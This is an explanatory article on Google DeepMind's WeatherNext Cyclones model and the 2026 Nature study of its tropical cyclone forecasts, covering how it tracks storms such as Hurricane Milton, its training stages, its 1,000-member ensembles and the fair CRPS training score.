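# WeatherNext Cyclones: the 2026 Nature study of Google DeepMind's tropical cyclone forecasts

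## How tropical cyclones are forecast and what the study compared

Google DeepMind and Google Research built WeatherNext Cyclones, an artificial intelligence (AI) model that forecasts tropical cyclones, the rotating storms called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. On 6 August 2026, *Nature* published the study that tested the model, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, by Alet, Andersson and colleagues. The central finding is that this single model predicts a storm's path, its strength and the reach of its winds about a day further ahead than the leading physics-based systems.

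That finding is based mostly on the storms of 2023 and 2024, the two years of the worldwide test. The authors added 2025 during peer review, but only for the North Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. The 2025 records for other regions were still provisional, as the authors told the referees in the article's *Peer Review File*.

Most of the paper's 32 authors work at Google, but four come from the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, three from the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA) in Colorado, and two from the UK Met Office. Having forecasters on the team makes it more likely that the tests measure what forecasters need. But it also means the study isn't an independent evaluation, because the NHC compiles the storm records used to check the forecasts in its two basins. However, one anonymous referee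 had separately checked the model's live forecasts and found them better than those of existing models at predicting the probabilities of different storm strengths and of rapid strengthening.

### What a forecast has to get right

A tropical cyclone gets its energy from warm sea water. Warm, moist air rises, the pressure beneath it falls, cooler air flows in, and the Earth's rotation makes the circulation spin, as Ferran Alet, the study's first author, explained to Hunt (2026) in *Ask a Scientist*.

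The track is the path of the storm's centre, and the track error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast centre and the observed one. Intensity is the storm's maximum sustained wind, here a one-minute average in knots (1 knot is 1.85 km/h). Storms with the same peak wind can differ greatly in size, so forecasters also predict wind radii, the distances that winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots reach from the centre in each of four quadrants, twelve distances in all. If a storm's peak wind is below one of these speeds, the radii for that speed are zero. Lead time is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes, so a forecast that starts from Monday noon and describes Thursday noon has a lead time of three days. Errors generally grow with lead time.

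Researchers score forecasts against a record of what the storm actually did, called its best track. After a storm is over, specialists review the observations and settle on its position, strength and size every six hours. A worldwide archive called IBTrACS collects these records from many agencies. The agencies don't all measure storms the same way. Some, for example, average the wind over ten minutes instead of one. Alet and colleagues therefore used only the US entries for their scores, because these exist for every ocean basin and follow one definition. A referee pointed out that the quality of those entries varies outside the basins where US forecasters have official responsibility.

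### From observations to an official forecast

Instruments cover the atmosphere unevenly, and their readings contain errors. Weather centres combine these readings with an earlier short-range forecast to make a best estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Meteorologists call this estimate the analysis and the process data assimilation.

A physics-based model starts from the analysis and solves the equations of the atmosphere numerically, in short time steps on a grid of points. An AI model also starts from the present state, but it applies relationships learned from decades of past weather. Wallace Hogsett of the NHC, another of the study's authors, describes the difference this way in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, and adds that the two kinds of model make different types of error, which is useful to a forecaster who has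 both. The AI model runs far faster. WeatherNext Cyclones still depends on a physics-based model, however, because one is needed to make the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) analysis it starts from. The system replaces only the forecasting step, and when a referee pressed the point, the authors agreed that it does not remove all dependence on numerical weather prediction.

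Forecasters also have to work with models that finish after the official forecast is due. The National Hurricane Center's June 2026 guide, *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, gives the example of the forecast cycle that begins at 12:00 UTC. The official forecast goes out at 15:00, but the main US global model does not finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. Forecasters therefore take the 06:00 run and shift it so that its six-hour forecast matches the storm's actual position and strength at 12:00. They call the shifted version an early model and the original a late one. WeatherNext Cyclones takes only minutes to run, but it has to wait for its analysis, and Alet and colleagues tested it in the same way, using six-hour-old runs corrected to the latest observations of the storm. The test therefore fairly reflects what would have been available to a forecaster at the time.

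Forecasters rarely follow one model. They look at several models, and at averages of models called consensus forecasts, then write the official forecast themselves. According to the NHC guide, the official forecast has smaller errors on average than any individual model. But in 2025 two AI models, including Google DeepMind's, had lower track errors than the official forecast, as the Miami television station Local 10 showed in *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

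### Why track and intensity needed different models

Winds on the scale of an ocean basin or larger steer a storm. To forecast the storm's track, a model has to predict those winds accurately, which it can do with a fairly coarse grid as long as the grid covers the globe. The storm's strength depends on conditions at a much smaller scale, above all the heat, moisture and thunderstorms around its core. The core may be only a few tens of kilometres wide, and a physics-based model needs several grid points across it to simulate what happens there.

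Limits on computation keep weather centres from running a fine grid everywhere. Halving the distance between grid points quadruples their number on the map and also forces the model to take shorter time steps, so the computation grows roughly eightfold. An ensemble multiplies the computation again, because it is a set of forecasts from the same starting time, whose differences express uncertainty. Each forecast is called a member, and their average is the ensemble mean. The first draft of the paper described a trade-off between large-scale circulation and small-scale processes. A referee objected that a forecast needs both, and that weather centres actually have to choose between resolution and ensemble size. The researchers agreed and rewrote the passage to say that a physics-based model run at high resolution must cover a smaller area and produce fewer members.

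The study compares Google DeepMind's forecasts with those of two main physics-based models, one global and one regional. ENS, the ECMWF's ensemble, covers the globe with 50 members on a grid of about 9 km. HAFS, the US Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System, covers one region at about 6 km, with an inner grid of about 2 km that moves with the storm. It produces a single forecast out to a little over five days. HAFS has two versions, and the study uses version A as its main regional comparison. The third comparison is with GenCast, Google DeepMind's earlier AI ensemble.

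| System | Type | Grid spacing | Forecasts per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | physics-based, global | about 9 km | 50 |
| HAFS | physics-based, regional | about 6 km, 2 km near the storm | 1 |
| GenCast | AI, global | about 28 km | 50 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | AI, global | about 28 km | 50, or 1,000 in its large version |

A fine grid improves forecasts on average, but it may not help for a particular storm. A Penn State course on tropical weather gives the example of Typhoon Doksuri in 2023. HAFS simulated the storm's core in great detail but predicted a central pressure of 917 millibars, which was below the storm's lowest estimated pressure of 926.

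Nor is the division of labour complete. The NHC includes HAFS in its track consensus. For intensity, forecasters have long used statistical models as well, which take facts about the storm's surroundings, such as the heat in the ocean below, and estimate the future wind from how past storms behaved in similar conditions. So the idea of inferring a storm's strength from its large-scale environment, without simulating the core, is older than the current AI models. What forecasters typically left out of their intensity forecasts were the best global track models, the ECMWF's included, because of their poor record, according to PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?*

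Alet and colleagues say they chose comparison systems that represent the best performance in 2023 and 2024 across track, intensity and wind radii. The study assumes that forecasters receive ENS after a delay of six hours, rather than the usual twelve, which favours ENS. The ECMWF refined the ENS grid from 0.2 to 0.1 degrees in June 2023, partway through the test period, but about three quarters of the storms worldwide came after the upgrade.

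HAFS is the more debatable choice because, among the physics-based models, PreventionWeb ranks two older US hurricane models, HWRF and HMON, above both versions of HAFS for intensity in 2024. The study's supplement partly addresses this concern by also comparing WeatherNext Cyclones with HWRF, HMON and the second version of HAFS in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. It reports lower intensity errors for the AI model at almost all lead times. The study also compares the single HAFS forecast with the mean of the AI model's ensemble, which has an advantage because averaging cancels some of the noise. The authors acknowledge this advantage but defend the comparison by arguing that forecasters use ensemble means in the same way.

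### AI forecasts before 2025

The first AI weather models to attract forecasters' attention appeared in 2022 and 2023. They were trained on ERA5, an ECMWF reconstruction of past global weather, and predicted cyclone tracks well. For storms from 2018 to 2021, GraphCast, a 2023 Google DeepMind model that makes a single forecast, had five-day track errors about 10 per cent lower than those of the ECMWF's main physics-based model.

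DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, scored GraphCast and three other AI models with the NHC's own procedure, on northern-hemisphere storms from May to November 2023. Track errors were comparable to those of the best operational models. Adding the AI models to the track consensus cut its errors by up to 11 per cent at the longer lead times, which DeMaria and colleagues equate to more than five years of normal progress. On intensity, the AI models did worse than the simplest statistical forecast, which uses only how storms usually develop and what the current storm has done recently. Forecasters define skill against this kind of baseline, so the AI models had no skill in forecasting intensity. They almost always weakened the storm, mostly within the first 24 hours. However, one of the four, an early model from the chip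 company NVIDIA, produced winds of more than 500 knots in three forecasts.

Models trained to reproduce ERA5 produce storms that are too weak because the surface winds in the data are too low. ERA5 has a grid spacing of about 31 km, and a storm's strongest winds occupy a much narrower band than that. GenCast has this problem. To make the comparison fairer, Alet and colleagues estimated GenCast's winds from its forecast of the pressure at the storm's centre, using a formula they tuned for the purpose. This reduced GenCast's intensity errors considerably.

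Other developers' AI models still had trouble with intensity when the *Nature* paper appeared. Local 10 reports that the ECMWF's own AI model beat its physics-based counterpart on tracks in 2025 but showed basically no skill on intensity. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026), published three days before the *Nature* paper, still described a persistent tendency of AI models to underestimate storms. Good intensity forecasts from an AI model on a 28 km grid were therefore much more surprising in 2026 than good tracks. DeMaria, Franklin and Kate Musgrave, who had documented the earlier failure, co-wrote the new study, which lends its findings some credibility.

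### One model, several names

Google's WeatherNext family of models includes WeatherNext Graph, which makes a single forecast, WeatherNext Gen, which is the operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext 2. The model in the study belongs with WeatherNext 2. Google DeepMind (2025) first presented it publicly on 12 June 2025, when it opened its Weather Lab website, and described it only as an experimental cyclone model. The authors called it CycloneCast in the manuscript sent to the referees. They renamed it WeatherNext Cyclones when they resubmitted, partly to show where it came from and partly because it forecasts the world's weather as well as its cyclones.

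Forecasters know the model by other labels. Its public label during the 2025 season was FNV3, according to Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones* page, which hosts a third-party adaptation of the released model. In NHC files, the mean of its 50 members appears as GDMN, and the early version, which is shifted to match the storm's current position and strength, appears as GDMI. Most outside comparisons of the 2025 season use GDMI. These labels can stay the same when the software changes, so a forecast marked GDMI in 2026 may not come from exactly the model that the study tested.

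WeatherNext 2 is a nearly identical model that also predicts winds 100 metres above the ground. *WeatherNext 3* (September 2026), a paper on the next generation, describes the two earlier models as extremely similar in performance and reports small but consistent improvements over WeatherNext 2 in forecasting both track and intensity.

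## How the model turns global weather into a storm forecast: Hurricane Milton, October 2024

Hurricane Milton struck Florida in October 2024, and the *Nature* paper uses it to show how the model works. The forecast starts at 00:00 UTC on Monday 7 October and predicts landfall about 66 hours later. It is one member of the ensemble, which the authors chose for illustration. According to the *Peer Review File*, a referee asked them to add Milton's observed track to the map so that readers could judge the forecast, but they declined because they intended the figure as a diagram of the method. The example is therefore not evidence that the model is accurate, but it is convenient for following a forecast from start to finish.

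### The weather that goes in

The forecast starts from two ECMWF analyses, for 18:00 UTC on 6 October and 00:00 UTC on 7 October. Together they show the state of the atmosphere and how it is changing. Each covers the globe on a grid with points every 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude, about 28 km apart at the equator. That makes 721 rows of 1,440 points, or just over a million in all.

At every point the network receives six quantities at 13 heights: temperature, humidity, the west–east wind, the south–north wind, the vertical motion of the air, and geopotential, which measures the height at which the air has a given pressure. Meteorologists label heights by pressure, and the 13 levels run from 1,000 hectopascals, near sea level, to 50 hectopascals, roughly 20 km up. Alet and colleagues also feed in five surface fields: the air temperature at 2 metres, the two wind components at 10 metres,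 the pressure at sea level and the temperature of the sea surface. That makes 83 numbers for each point and about 86 million for each analysis. The network also receives a few facts that don't depend on the weather, such as the height of the terrain, whether a point is land or sea, the local time of day and the time of year.

These inputs do not include Milton's official position or wind speed. The network has to identify the storm from the two analyses, where the storm's winds are too weak, as they are in ERA5. The forecasters' observations of the storm are used only after the run, in the correction that turns a late forecast into an early one.

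WeatherNext Cyclones needs a starting analysis from the ECMWF's physics-based system, which uses observations made within three hours of the analysis's nominal time. Hugging Face describes the released model as designed for this operational analysis, not for a reconstruction like ERA5. The training data also came from a physics-based model, which the ECMWF used to make ERA5.

If the ECMWF had placed Milton too far west on 7 October, the AI forecast would have started too far west as well. One referee pointed to AI systems such as FuXi Weather that work more directly from observations. The authors added a citation, but their model still starts from the ECMWF's analysis.

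### Sixty steps to day 15

The network uses the two analyses to predict the world's weather at 06:00 UTC on 7 October. The software then replaces the older analysis with this prediction and runs the network again to get the weather at 12:00. The forecast reaches day 15 after 60 of these six-hour steps, and Milton comes ashore at about the eleventh.

Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, described this procedure for an earlier version of the model that forecast only the weather. If X₀ and X₋₁ are the two analyses and X₁ to X₆₀ the states that follow, the probability of a whole 15-day forecast is a product of single steps:

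p(X₁, …, X₆₀ | X₀, X₋₁) = p(X₁ | X₀, X₋₁) × p(X₂ | X₁, X₀) × … × p(X₆₀ | X₅₉, X₅₈)

So the network only has to learn to predict the next state from the previous two. Each step also uses random numbers, so a second run from the same analyses gives a different but equally plausible forecast. One 15-day forecast takes just under a minute on a single TPU v5p, one of Google's AI chips.

At every step the network also predicts the rain that fell in the previous six hours and a set of maps describing tropical cyclones, but the software doesn't feed either into the next step. The developers left rain out of the inputs because the operational analysis has no usable rainfall value at its starting time. Milton's predicted track and strength come from the cyclone maps.

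### Turning storm records into maps

Best-track records are tables with one row for each storm at each time. A weather network produces maps with a value at each of a million points, nearly all of which are far from any tropical cyclone at a given moment. To train one network on both kinds of data, Alet and colleagues convert the tables into maps.

The first map shows where storms exist. Its value is 1 at Milton's centre, falls away around it in a Gaussian curve with a length scale of 120 km, and is zero far from any storm. Because the bump is broad, a near miss overlaps the right answer, and the training score improves as the predicted centre moves closer. With a simpler map that marked only the grid cell containing the centre, a forecast one cell out would score no better than one that put the storm in the wrong ocean.

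A referee asked why the authors chose 120 km, since so much depends on it. They replied that the bump has to span several grid cells to give a useful training signal, yet be small enough that the bumps for two storms don't overlap. They also based the size on the discs that the ECMWF and the NHC use to check wind probabilities. They wrote that no two storms in the historical record were within 240 km of each other at the same time, but elsewhere in the reply they mentioned rare exceptions, when two storms circle each other closely. They didn't try other values because each would have required retraining the model, which takes a lot of computation, so nobody knows how sensitive the results are to this choice.

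Each remaining map holds one property of the storm: peak wind, central pressure, the distance from the centre to the strongest winds, or one of the twelve wind radii. The value at a point is what the property would be if a storm were centred there. The maps hold Milton's values near its recorded centre and are empty everywhere else. The training score skips the empty cells, so the network's predictions there don't affect it.

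Because the network predicts a storm's existence and strength in separate maps, uncertainty about the storm's position lowers the existence value without changing the predicted wind speed. If the network instead predicted a single map of hurricane winds, with zeros wherever there was no hurricane, it would tend to predict something between the true wind and zero when the position was uncertain, making strong storms appear too weak.

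Storm maps like these would be difficult for GenCast, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and refines it into a forecast over about 40 passes through the network. During training, a diffusion model's input includes a noisy copy of the correct answer. A map that is empty except around Milton would reveal the storm's position even through the noise. WeatherNext Cyclones produces each step in a single pass and takes no storm map as input, so it avoids this problem. The authors told the referees that a diffusion model could probably learn the same task, but only with heavy tuning or changes to its design.

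The storm maps are nearly empty, so ordinary training would give them little influence compared with the weather fields. To compensate, the researchers gave storm existence, peak wind and central pressure a weight of 10 in the training score. They also trained the model on wind speeds from four agencies, in China, India, Réunion and Australia, whose records they left out of the evaluation. For each agency, they fitted a straight line to convert its wind speeds to the US scale, using storms that both it and the US had measured between 1979 and 2015. The average of the converted speeds was an additional training target.

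### Reading the track off the maps

A separate program, the tracker, turns the maps back into a table. In tests on past storms, it starts from the best-track position. In live use there is no best track yet, so it starts from TCVitals, the real-time reports of storms' positions and strength. At each six-hour step, the tracker looks near the storm's previous position for a bump in the existence map and follows it. It rejects a candidate if the amount of the bump around it is below 0.3. The authors chose that cut-off by judgement, because a real storm's bump peaks at 1.

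Once the tracker has found the storm's centre, it reads the wind, pressure and radii from the other maps. The centre usually falls between grid points, so the tracker blends the values at the four surrounding points, giving more weight to the nearer ones. The version in use until September 2025 blended them differently and blurred the wind radii. The result for Milton is one row of numbers every six hours, much like a best-track record.

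Conventional trackers, such as the widely used program TempestExtremes, work on the weather fields instead. They look for a minimum in surface pressure with warm air above it, then take the strongest wind nearby as the storm's intensity. On a 28 km grid that wind is too low, so they underestimate the intensity. The learned maps avoid this because the network trains directly on recorded wind speeds and can infer them from the analysis's pressure, humidity, temperature aloft and winds well away from the core.

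Each forecast in effect contains two versions of Milton. One is a broad, rather weak vortex in the weather fields, which interacts with the surrounding weather and moves with it from step to step. The other is the set of numbers in the storm maps, with realistic winds. Their positions are similar. When Alet and colleagues ran TempestExtremes on the weather fields, its track errors were close to those of the learned tracker. The two versions differ in strength, which is why the model has storm maps.

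One referee worried that the storm's properties might jump from one step to the next, because the network computes them afresh each time from the two preceding weather states, without using the storm's own previous values. The authors chose this design because live storm reports contain different errors from reviewed best tracks, and a network trained on the reviewed values might do badly with the live ones. They argued that erratic winds would have produced many false alarms of rapid intensification, which they did not see, and that forecasters using the model had not complained of jumps. This is reasonable evidence about wind speed but weaker evidence about position, because according to the supplement, the September 2025 upgrade added a step to stop the tracker from jumping.

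The tracker can also start a new track when a bump appears where no storm exists yet. The authors didn't score storm formation separately because they consider records of when and where storms form particularly noisy. Their tests of wind and track probabilities cover it indirectly, since a model that misses new storms scores worse on them.

### Inside the network

The points on a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles, which makes the grid poorly suited to the main calculation. The network therefore first transfers the data to a mesh that covers the globe almost evenly. The designers built the mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, by splitting every triangle into four in each of six rounds. This gives 40,962 points, or nodes, about one for every 25 grid points.

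At each node the network holds a list of 768 numbers that summarise the weather around it. These lists pass through 24 layers of a graph transformer. Each layer updates every node's list using the lists of nodes up to 32 links away, with weights calculated from the lists' contents. Neighbouring nodes are roughly 120 km apart, so in a single layer the node nearest Milton can take in information from almost 4,000 km away, far enough to cover the large-scale winds that steer the storm. After the last layer, the network transfers the results back to the grid as the next weather state and the storm maps.

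The network isn't simulating Milton's core, because the core would fit between two nodes of the mesh. In response to a referee, the authors replaced wording that suggested the model resolves a storm's fine structure. They now say that it infers a storm's properties from the large-scale weather. Why such coarse data are enough is still an open research question, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

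The network closely follows GenCast's design but is larger. GenCast has 16 layers, uses lists of 512 numbers, and has about 57 million adjustable parameters. The developers trained four copies of the new network separately, each from a different random start and each with about 180 million parameters. The system uses all four.

### Six stages of training

Training goes from plentiful, coarse weather data to the scarcer data that matter most for live forecasts.

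| Stage | What the network trains on | Training updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | ERA5 weather on a coarse 1° grid, at first in 12-hour steps | 500,000 |
| 3 | the move to the 0.25° grid | 32,000 |
| 4 | storm maps, adjusting only the part of the network that produces them | 5,000 |
| 5 | ERA5 weather and storm maps together, adjusting the whole network | 20,000 |
| 6 | operational ECMWF analyses and storm maps together, over one to eight steps in a row | 18,000 |

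The ERA5 data run from January 1979 to January 2018, with a state of the atmosphere every six hours. Together with the later analyses, they come to nearly 20 terabytes, according to Google DeepMind. The storm archive holds just under 5,000 storms. Because storm data are so much scarcer than general weather data, the network first learns how the atmosphere behaves and is trained on the storm records only after half a million updates. The fourth stage is a warm-up, because the part of the network that produces the storm maps starts out untrained, and adjusting everything at once could damage what the rest has already learned.

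The last stage of training switches from ERA5 to the ECMWF's operational analyses, the kind of data the model receives in live use. ERA5 comes from a version of the ECMWF's model used in 2016, and it isn't available in real time. The operational analyses come from whichever version was current at the time, and contain only observations that had arrived by then. The developers repeated the training for each test year, using data up to the end of the year before, so the version they tested on the storms of 2024 had not trained on Milton.

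In the last stage, the network also trains on its own output. It predicts one step, then two in a row, and finally eight, with the error averaged over all of them. This trains it to handle the small errors that build up when it uses its own predictions as input. Eight steps cover two days, although the authors told a referee that they train on three. Either way, most of a 15-day forecast lies beyond the longest sequence used in training. In their 2025 preprint, Alet and colleagues found multi-step training helpful but not essential.

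Multi-step training can also do harm. *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compared versions of ECMWF's AI weather model. Fine-tuning with multi-step training improved the tracks considerably but left storms far too weak. Fine-tuning without it kept most of the track improvement and produced much better intensities. The ECMWF model had no storm maps, so its intensities came from the weather fields. WeatherNext Cyclones may avoid the problem because it takes a storm's wind from maps trained on real wind speeds, but its developers haven't reported testing this.

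Training one copy takes about four days and 560 chip-days of computing. With four copies, that makes over 2,000 chip-days for each yearly version.

### Whether the two kinds of data need one model

The storm maps never influence the next weather state. In a physics-based model such as HAFS, by contrast, a stronger core changes the winds around it, and those winds affect the core. One referee concluded that WeatherNext Cyclones is best understood as a global weather model with a storm diagnostic attached. The referee asked why the two should be trained together, when one could train a separate program to estimate storm properties from a good weather model's forecasts.

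The authors agreed that the influence runs one way during a forecast, but they called joint training "critical". They argued that a separate program would have fewer than 5,000 storms to learn from, whereas a joint network can reuse what it has learned about the atmosphere from decades of global weather. They also expected the storm records to improve how the network represents the weather around a cyclone, and added that one model is easier to maintain than two. To support joint training, they ran two new comparisons and told the referee that it substantially reduced intensity errors and significantly reduced track errors.

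The published supplement makes more modest claims than the letter and separates two effects that the letter treats as one, using two comparisons on storms from 2023. In the first, Alet and colleagues applied the same conventional tracker to the weather fields from the weather-only network and the jointly trained one, so any difference has to come from joint training. With joint training, track errors fell slightly, and the difference was statistically significant only at lead times between 5.25 and 7 days. Intensity errors hardly changed.

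The second comparison keeps the jointly trained network and changes only the method of extracting the storm. Replacing the conventional tracker with the learned storm maps and their tracker reduced intensity errors throughout the week. It also slightly improved tracks at short lead times, because the new tracker can place a centre between grid points, and early track errors are small enough that rounding to the nearest point matters. The gain in intensity therefore comes from predicting storm properties directly, with recorded storms as the target. Joint training on its own slightly improves tracks late in the week. It doesn't seem to help or harm the general weather forecast, where the two networks differ no more than one would expect from training the same network twice.

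Neither comparison tests the referee's proposal. To test it, the authors would have had to train a separate program on storm records, give it the output of the finished weather-only network, and compare its intensity forecasts with those of the joint model. Without that test, the claim that joint training is critical is plausible but unproven, since it rests on an argument about scarce data.

Later evidence from the ECMWF counts against it, at least for intensity. AIFS-TC, which Maier-Gerber and colleagues described in August 2026, is an add-on of this sort. It takes a finished forecast from the ECMWF's AI weather model and uses the predicted track and the weather around the storm to estimate the error in the forecast intensity. It was trained on storms from only nine years, 2016 to 2024. On the storms of 2025, it reduced the average bias in wind speed from almost 29 knots too low to about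 2 too low. Its average error was around 11 knots, statistically indistinguishable from that of Google DeepMind's model.

So a separate program can learn to forecast peak wind from far fewer storms than the authors had, but it doesn't do everything the joint model does. The add-on corrects wind speed and central pressure, takes its track from the underlying forecast, and in its first version works on a single forecast instead of an ensemble. It hadn't run in real time when ECMWF published the results, whereas forecasters had already used WeatherNext Cyclones through the 2025 season.

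## How the model produces up to 1,000 different forecasts

The network makes a different forecast for Milton each time it runs, because every six-hour step uses new random numbers. An ensemble of these forecasts helps a forecaster only if they vary by the right amount. When 30 per cent of them show hurricane winds hitting a town, such winds should hit about 30 per cent of the time. Each forecast must also show weather that could really happen.

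The developers call their method a functional generative network (FGN). Alet and colleagues introduced it in their 2025 preprint, using a weather forecasting model that had no storm maps. They later incorporated the preprint into the *Nature* paper, and one referee complained in both rounds of review that the manuscript still made the method look new.

### Thirty-two random numbers and four networks

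At every step of each forecast, the software draws 32 random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It multiplies them by a learned matrix and passes the result to the network's normalisation layers. These layers rescale the numbers inside the network to keep them within a steady range, then multiply and shift them by learned amounts, which in WeatherNext Cyclones depend on the 32 random numbers.

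The amounts are the same at every point on the globe. A new draw therefore changes the way the network calculates the weather everywhere at once, instead of adding separate noise at each place. The effect still differs from place to place, because the weather there differs. Alet and colleagues describe this as a random change to the network's parameters:

θ = θ* + Δε

Here θ* is the average set of parameters, ε is the random draw, and Δ is a matrix that turns the draw into changes in the parameters. Training adjusts both θ* and Δ, so the network learns how much its forecasts should vary and in what ways. A full 15-day forecast uses 60 draws, or 1,920 random numbers. Each draw affects a predicted state of the atmosphere, which contains about 87 million values.

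Physics-based ensembles do something similar when they randomly vary the parameters that represent processes too small for the grid. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) describes how the ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS-ENS, also adds noise through normalisation layers but draws separate noise at each of 40,320 points. The researchers behind the *Nature* paper told its referees that adding independent noise directly to a network's inputs or outputs tended to leave fine-grained artefacts in the forecast. This was an informal observation, and they did not claim that such noise could never work.

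The forecasts also vary because they come from four separately trained copies of the network, each of which learned slightly different relationships from the same data. Each forecast uses a single copy for all 60 steps. *WeatherNext 3* explains that a network learns to match the spread of its forecasts to its errors on the training data, but its errors on new weather are larger. Forecasts from one copy would therefore tend to be too similar. The WeatherNext 3 model uses only two copies and gets more variety by switching off random parts of the network.

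In the *Peer Review File*, a referee asked what would happen with fewer than four copies. The authors replied that they had informally tried more than four and seen no significant gain, but they gave no results for fewer. During development of the weather-only model, one copy produced several unstable forecasts for 2022, so the researchers discarded it and trained a replacement.

### What the ensemble leaves out

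The four copies represent uncertainty about the model itself, which learned from limited data. The random numbers represent uncertainty about how the weather will develop. Two atmospheres that look identical on a 28 km grid can differ in details too small for the grid to show, and those differences grow with time.

The system does not vary the starting analysis, so all 1,000 forecasts for Milton begin from the same two states of the atmosphere, even though the ECMWF can only estimate those states. ENS, by contrast, starts each of its 50 members from a slightly different state. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) also varied the starting states when they tested GenCast. The first draft of the *Nature* paper suggested that FGN covered uncertainty in the starting states, but the authors corrected this after a referee objected.

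Training may partly make up for the omission. The network trains on real analyses, including their errors, so it can learn to vary its forecasts enough to cover the errors that a typical analysis causes. But it receives no direct information about how reliable a particular analysis is, so the ensemble might not widen if the ECMWF had unusually few observations around Milton on 7 October.

### Scoring two forecasts at a time

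A network trained to minimise the squared error of a single forecast tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes. At long lead times this average looks blurred, and it gives no idea of the range of possibilities. WeatherNext Cyclones instead trains on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole distribution of forecasts with what happened. Lower scores are better. For an observed value y, the definition is:

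CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less. The second term is 0 when z is below the observed value and 1 otherwise, which is what a certain and correct forecast would give. The score adds up the squared difference between the two over all values of z.

An ensemble provides only a sample of the forecast distribution. Alet and colleagues therefore use a version called the fair CRPS, which corrects for the small number of members. For N members it is:

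fair CRPS = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − y| − [1/(2N(N − 1))] Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first sum measures how far the members are from the observation. The second runs over every ordered pair of members and measures how far they are from each other. Training uses two members at a time, so the formula becomes:

(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2

Suppose a storm's observed wind is 100 knots and the two members predict 80 and 90. Their errors are 20 and 10, which average 15. The predictions are 10 knots apart, and subtracting half of that distance from the average error gives a score of 10. If the members predict 90 and 105, the average error and half the distance between the predictions are both 7.5, so the score is 0.

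In both cases, as with any two members, the score is the distance from the observation to the interval between them. The interval from 80 to 90 ends 10 knots short of 100, so the score is 10 knots, while the interval from 90 to 105 contains 100, so the score is zero. When the observation lies between the members, their errors add up to the distance between them, and the terms cancel. When it lies outside, only the distance to the nearer member remains.

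The network can't get a perfect score by always predicting one very low value and one very high one, because it draws the two members independently and nothing guarantees that they fall on opposite sides of the observation. If the distribution is very wide, both members will often land far from it on the same side.

Suppose the wind is equally likely to turn out to be 90 or 110 knots, and compare three ways of forecasting it:

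| What each member predicts | Average score |
|---|---|
| always 100 | 10 |
| 90 or 110, with equal chances | 5 |
| 80 or 120, with equal chances | 10 |

In the last row, the members fall on opposite sides of the observation half the time and score 0. The other half of the time, both are 80 or both are 120. They then miss the observation by 10 or 30 knots and score 20 on average, so the overall average is 10. The forecast with the correct probabilities gets the best average score, and the same holds for any distribution of a single quantity. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

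A referee asked why the developers used only two members in training. Two is the minimum for the formula. More members would make each estimate less noisy but would not change what the network learns on average, and the developers preferred to use the same computation on more weather situations. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes another AI ensemble, warns that the fair CRPS can cause problems in training, although its developers saw occasional instability only in the early stages.

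The training software calculates this score separately for every variable, height and location, then takes a weighted average. In multi-step training, it also averages over the steps, weighting each equally. Another referee suggested giving later steps less weight, but the authors kept the weights equal because they wanted the network to do well at lead times longer than those it had trained on.

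### From one forecast to 1,000

GenCast generates each new state of the weather by refining random noise, so different noise leads to a different forecast. Each 12-hour step takes about 40 passes through the network, so a 15-day forecast, which has 30 steps, takes about 1,200 passes.

WeatherNext Cyclones runs its network once for each of a forecast's 60 steps. That network is larger than GenCast's, so each run takes more computation, but a complete forecast takes just under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, compared with about eight minutes for GenCast. This speed makes very large ensembles practical.

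For the regular ensemble, each of the four copies makes 16 forecasts, which run in parallel on 64 chips. The software then selects 50 of the 64 forecasts, taking 13 from each of the first two copies and 12 from each of the others. For the large ensemble, each copy makes another 240 forecasts, spread over 256 chips. This brings the total to 1,024, and the software selects 1,000 of them, again balanced across the four copies.

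The large ensemble takes about 20 minutes on the 256 chips, including the time to save the results. Each chip makes only about four forecasts, so most of that time probably goes on saving the data and other overheads. The smallest non-zero probability that an ensemble can represent is 2 per cent with 50 members and 0.1 per cent with 1,000. This difference matters for rare but dangerous events. But all 1,000 members come from the same four networks and the same analysis, so adding members doesn't remove an error that all four networks share.

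### Can separate scores produce coherent weather?

The training score checks each value separately, which worried one of the referees. Suppose two neighbouring towns always have the same wind, 90 knots half the time and 110 knots the other half. A model that picked 90 or 110 knots with equal probability, independently for each town, would get the best possible average score in both. Yet half of its forecasts would give the towns different winds, which never happens.

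Statisticians call the probabilities for one value its marginal distribution, and those for all the values together the joint distribution. The referee pointed out that a model could have excellent marginal distributions and still produce physically impossible weather, for example by breaking the balance between pressure and wind or losing the connections between distant regions. The referee also suspected that such errors would build up over a long forecast and make it unrealistic.

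GenCast has less of this problem because it is explicitly trained to model the joint distribution of the next weather state. Some developers who train with the CRPS add a second score to encourage coherence. FourCastNet 3's training, for example, also scores the patterns in each map at different spatial scales. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) recommends a similar addition and reports that models trained with the CRPS tend to produce too little fine detail.

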